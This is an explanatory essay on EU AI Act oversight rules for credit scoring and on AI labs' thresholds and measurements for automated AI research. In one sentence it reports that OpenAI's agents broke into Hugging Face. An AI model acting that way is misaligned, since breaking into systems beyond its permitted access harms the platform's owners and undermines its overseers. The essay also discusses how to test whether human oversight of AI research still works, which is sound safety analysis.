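The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose, so a provider can't escape the high-risk category simply by requiring someone to approve each result. The category includes systems for judging people's creditworthiness. The AI Act exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural tasks or prepare for an assessment, such as those that sort documents or find duplicates, but not systems that profile people. The CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling.

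The bank's study of departing customers would normally fall outside the category, because the Commission lists customer segmentation and personalised marketing as exempt when they play no part in judging creditworthiness. The bank would have to reconsider if someone noticed that customers likely to leave also repay less often, and added each customer's estimated likelihood of leaving to the loan model.

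Article 14 sets the oversight rule for high-risk systems. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to that job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
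- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The oversight measures must also match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. So a system that only recommends a loan decision should not by default get the same oversight as one that pays out the money.

Providing a stop button is easier than showing that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. The requirement on automation bias has a further weakness, since an officer who can define the bias in a training course may still accept a wrong score later. Inspectors could check that the course took place much more easily than they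 could check its effect.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, because technical standards and national arrangements were late. For AI in regulated products, it now applies from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without any duty under Article 14. If an agent updates the model every month, it is harder to judge whether the design has changed significantly. Refitting the same formula to new records might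 not count, but changing the definition of failing to repay probably would.

### Does Article 14 reach the agent that built the model?

The scoring model is covered because its purpose is to judge applicants. It is less clear whether the agent that built the model is also covered, and none of the Commission's examples of credit scoring involves such an agent. Three of the draft's general principles help answer this question.

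A system's intended purpose comes from what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. The European Commission warns that if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system can count as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales examples promote it. A data agent could therefore count as high-risk if its brochure shows a bank using it to build a credit score.

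The draft also treats linked AI systems as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. It applies the same rule to agents that work through linked actions. A company that changes the purpose of a general system can take on the provider's duties. If the bank turns a general data agent into a credit-scoring agent, it may have to meet obligations that would otherwise fall on the vendor.

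The table applies these principles to the bank. The answers for the agent are interpretations, since the draft doesn't discuss these cases.

| What the bank does | Is the model high-risk? | Is the agent high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a scoring model once, and the data team tests it and runs it separately | Yes | Probably not, unless its provider presents it as suitable for credit scoring |
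| The agent keeps updating the model and uses it to score each applicant | Yes | Probably, as part of the same system |
| The agent predicts which customers will leave, for marketing only | No | No |

The first arrangement leaves a gap in oversight because Article 14 covers systems in use, and the agent makes its most important choices before then. Suppose it drops past borrowers whose income is missing, and most of them were self-employed. A loan officer who later sees a self-employed applicant's score can override it, but has no reason to suspect that the model learned from very few similar borrowers. The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct certain biases, which could expose the problem, but this is a different safeguard from having someone watch the agent and stop it when it drops the records.

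The reasoning in SCHUFA supports covering the earlier step as well. The CJEU refused to treat a score as mere preparation when it largely determined what the lender did, and an agent's choice of records can largely determine a score. The comparison is limited because a score concerns one person, while building a model affects thousands of people without deciding about any of them. The Commission's draft is not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

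### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

AI companies apply the distinction between assisting and replacing people to their own staff. Much AI research is data analysis, since researchers run experiments, compare results and decide what to try next. If AI takes over this work, it may gain new abilities faster than people can test them or prepare for them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development. As evidence of that, OpenAI would accept either an agent that is a superhuman research scientist or a new generation of model developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a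 pace the company could sustain for several months.

OpenAI requires stronger security controls at High, the level that corresponds to assistance. At Critical, which corresponds to full substitution, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

These definitions date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), still included evaluations for High self-improvement, so OpenAI had kept at least that category.

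Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* play the same role at those companies. The table compares the 2025 versions of all three documents. Companies revise these rules often, so the table shows the kinds of test they have used, not every rule in force in December 2026.

| Company | Assistance or speed-up | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A capable engineering assistant for every researcher (High), or progress at five times the 2024 pace (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist (Critical) |
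| Anthropic | A dramatic acceleration of AI progress | The whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress well above its historical rate | The whole job of any team at Google that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

The companies' tests for whether a model can replace researchers set very different thresholds. A model could do everything an entry-level researcher does and still be unable to run a team, let alone outperform every scientist. "Automating research" can therefore mean three different things, depending on which company uses the phrase.

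An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how a "superhuman research scientist" differs from a model that already beats people at some narrow research tasks. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside organisation had evaluated, and argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That demand is reasonable because OpenAI would lose a great deal of money by halting development. Besides access to the model, outside evaluators would need internal records of how long research takes, because "High" and the fivefold pace both describe the model's effect on OpenAI's work.

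Crossing a Critical line may not stop development for long. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its first model to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated two days later. This is compatible with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards. It suggests that crossing a Critical threshold for self-improvement would also make further development conditional on safeguards, so their quality would matter as much as the wording of the threshold.

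### One model can pass one test and fail another

A simple formula shows how the tests come apart. Let p be the share of a project's calendar time taken up by work that AI takes over, and s how many times faster AI does that work. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p/s + 1 − p)

Suppose model A does 80% of the work almost instantly, so that p/s is close to zero. The project then runs 1/0.2, or five, times as fast. People still do the remaining 20%, including choosing the experiments and judging the results. Model A meets OpenAI's fivefold speed test even though it can't do anyone's whole job.

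Model B can do everything the researchers do, also almost instantly. But training runs take up half of the calendar time, and people only wait while they finish. B can't shorten those runs, so although it replaces the entire staff, the project speeds up by only 1/0.5, or two times, well short of the fivefold test.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A capable assistant for every researcher | Pass | Pass |
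| An entry-level researcher's whole job | Fail | Pass |
| Any research team's whole job | Fail | Pass, if the cost is similar |
| Five times the 2024 pace | Pass | Fail |

One advantage of OpenAI's Critical threshold is that either sign is enough to meet it. A would meet it through speed, and B would probably meet it as a superhuman scientist. A company that tested only for replacement would miss A, which is the more dangerous of the two if the main worry is that progress will move faster than safety work.

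However, the speed test detects a speedup late. In OpenAI's example, a new generation of model arrives in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If the company waited four months, or about 17 weeks, to be sure that the new pace would last, four generations could arrive, as much progress as about 85 weeks would have brought in 2024. OpenAI calls the speed measure a "lagging indicator", so it can only be a backstop to tests of what the model can do.

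### What the companies have measured

Evidence on whether a model has reached these thresholds comes mainly from benchmarks, staff surveys and internal records of research progress. Benchmarks such as MLE-bench can show whether a model completes well-specified engineering tasks, but they show little about its effect on a real laboratory. Anthropic has asked its own staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Staff know the job, but people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as participants in the 2024 reproduction events did.

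OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that, in its own research, its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

The 46% measures substitution, but only for tasks that staff chose to hand over. The agents have improved by more than the doubling suggests if researchers now give them harder tasks than in March, and by less if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well and hand over mostly those. The figure also excludes partial help. An agent that finds the cause of a bug but then fails the task may have saved its user two hours, yet it is counted the same way as an agent that wasted two hours.

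OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, five times what the bank pays for an eight-hour day from an analyst at $60 an hour. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but the amount shows how heavily its staff rely on them. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both goals suggest replacing people, but the AI finishes only 46% of short assignments alone, so it still needs a supervisor.

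Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

The 88% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because the 88% covers all code changes and the 46% covers only research tasks of a certain length that staff handed over. The 88% also counts any human contribution, however small, so it doesn't show how much human work remains. Suppose 100 changes used to take two hours each. If people now spend ten minutes on each of 88 changes and none on the other 12, human work has fallen by 93%, from 200 hours to fewer than 15. If they spend two hours correcting each of the 88, it has fallen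 by only 12%.

Google DeepMind's steady index is more informative because it measures results. It suggests that writing code wasn't what limited progress. Developers elsewhere similarly wrote far more code with AI but released only somewhat more software. AI could still have contributed a lot if progress would otherwise have slowed as the remaining problems got harder. This may partly explain how Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, could say a month later that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). He may also have been describing newer work.

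### Better methods, weaker judgement

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research, which is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

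Each failure came with a score, so an agent could try a method, check whether the score improved and try again. Linacre's agent had the same advantage when it searched for rules for matching names. The result is strong evidence that agents can replace people at improving a known score, at least on small models, but weaker evidence that they could decide which failures to measure, since people had already done that.

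Baig, Joren and Benton tested something closer to that decision in *TASTE* (August 2026). They asked models which proposal for safety research was better in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

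Even the 60% score, about 55 correct answers out of 92, is barely distinguishable from guessing. Guessing would give 46 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √92/2, or about 4.8, so 55 is just under two standard deviations above chance. The human score, about 71 correct answers, is more than five above. A score somewhat below 50% may also be due to chance and doesn't show that a model tends to choose bad proposals.

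*TASTE* scores models against the experts' judgements, so a model would lose marks for recognising a good idea the experts had missed. The experts' judgement is also imperfect, and nobody knows yet which of the proposals would have worked. The test can therefore show only that models choose research differently from experts, not that they choose badly. That difference is still a reason to keep experts in charge of the choice, because there was no sign in the rerun that general improvements in models have fixed the problem.

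Together, the two results describe something like model A. A laboratory could have agents test hundreds of methods while people choose the problems. Its research might speed up a great deal even though AI would still fail a test of whether it could do a researcher's whole job. The laboratory could also go wrong quickly, by pursuing a poorly chosen measure much further than people alone could.

### How uplift studies can miss the end of assistance

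Uplift studies avoid the mistake substitution tests make with model A, but they can make a different one because most don't test AI working alone. Here are invented scores for a research task in two successive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40 | 40 |
| People with AI | 60 | 85 |
| AI alone | 20 | 85 |
| **Uplift** (people with AI, minus people alone) | **20** | **45** |
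| **People's contribution** (people with AI, minus AI alone) | **40** | **0** |

In year 2, people no longer add anything to the score, but a company that measured only uplift would conclude that AI had become a much better assistant. The experiment by Nadgir and colleagues came close to this situation, since the agent needed no help in most of the "assisted" sessions.

The missing comparison matters for safety because the company's precautions may depend on people who are still present but no longer affect the result. If the rules for assistance assume that a researcher would notice a dangerous experiment, they stop working when the researcher only starts the agent and reads its summary, even though uplift would keep rising during that shift.

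But a contribution of zero would not be a reason to remove the person, because rare events barely affect an average score. Someone who adds nothing in 999 runs may still stop the thousandth. A company would need to test for this separately, by planting dangerous or faulty runs and checking whether anyone intervenes.

The bank could use the same subtraction on its loan decisions, by recording what the model alone would have decided for each applicant and comparing that with what the officers decided. If the two differ in only three of 1,000 cases, the bank has good reason to suspect that it is "drawing strongly" on the score. It could then review those three cases and a sample of the rest to see whether the officers are judging well and rarely need to disagree with the model, or whether they have stopped reading the files.
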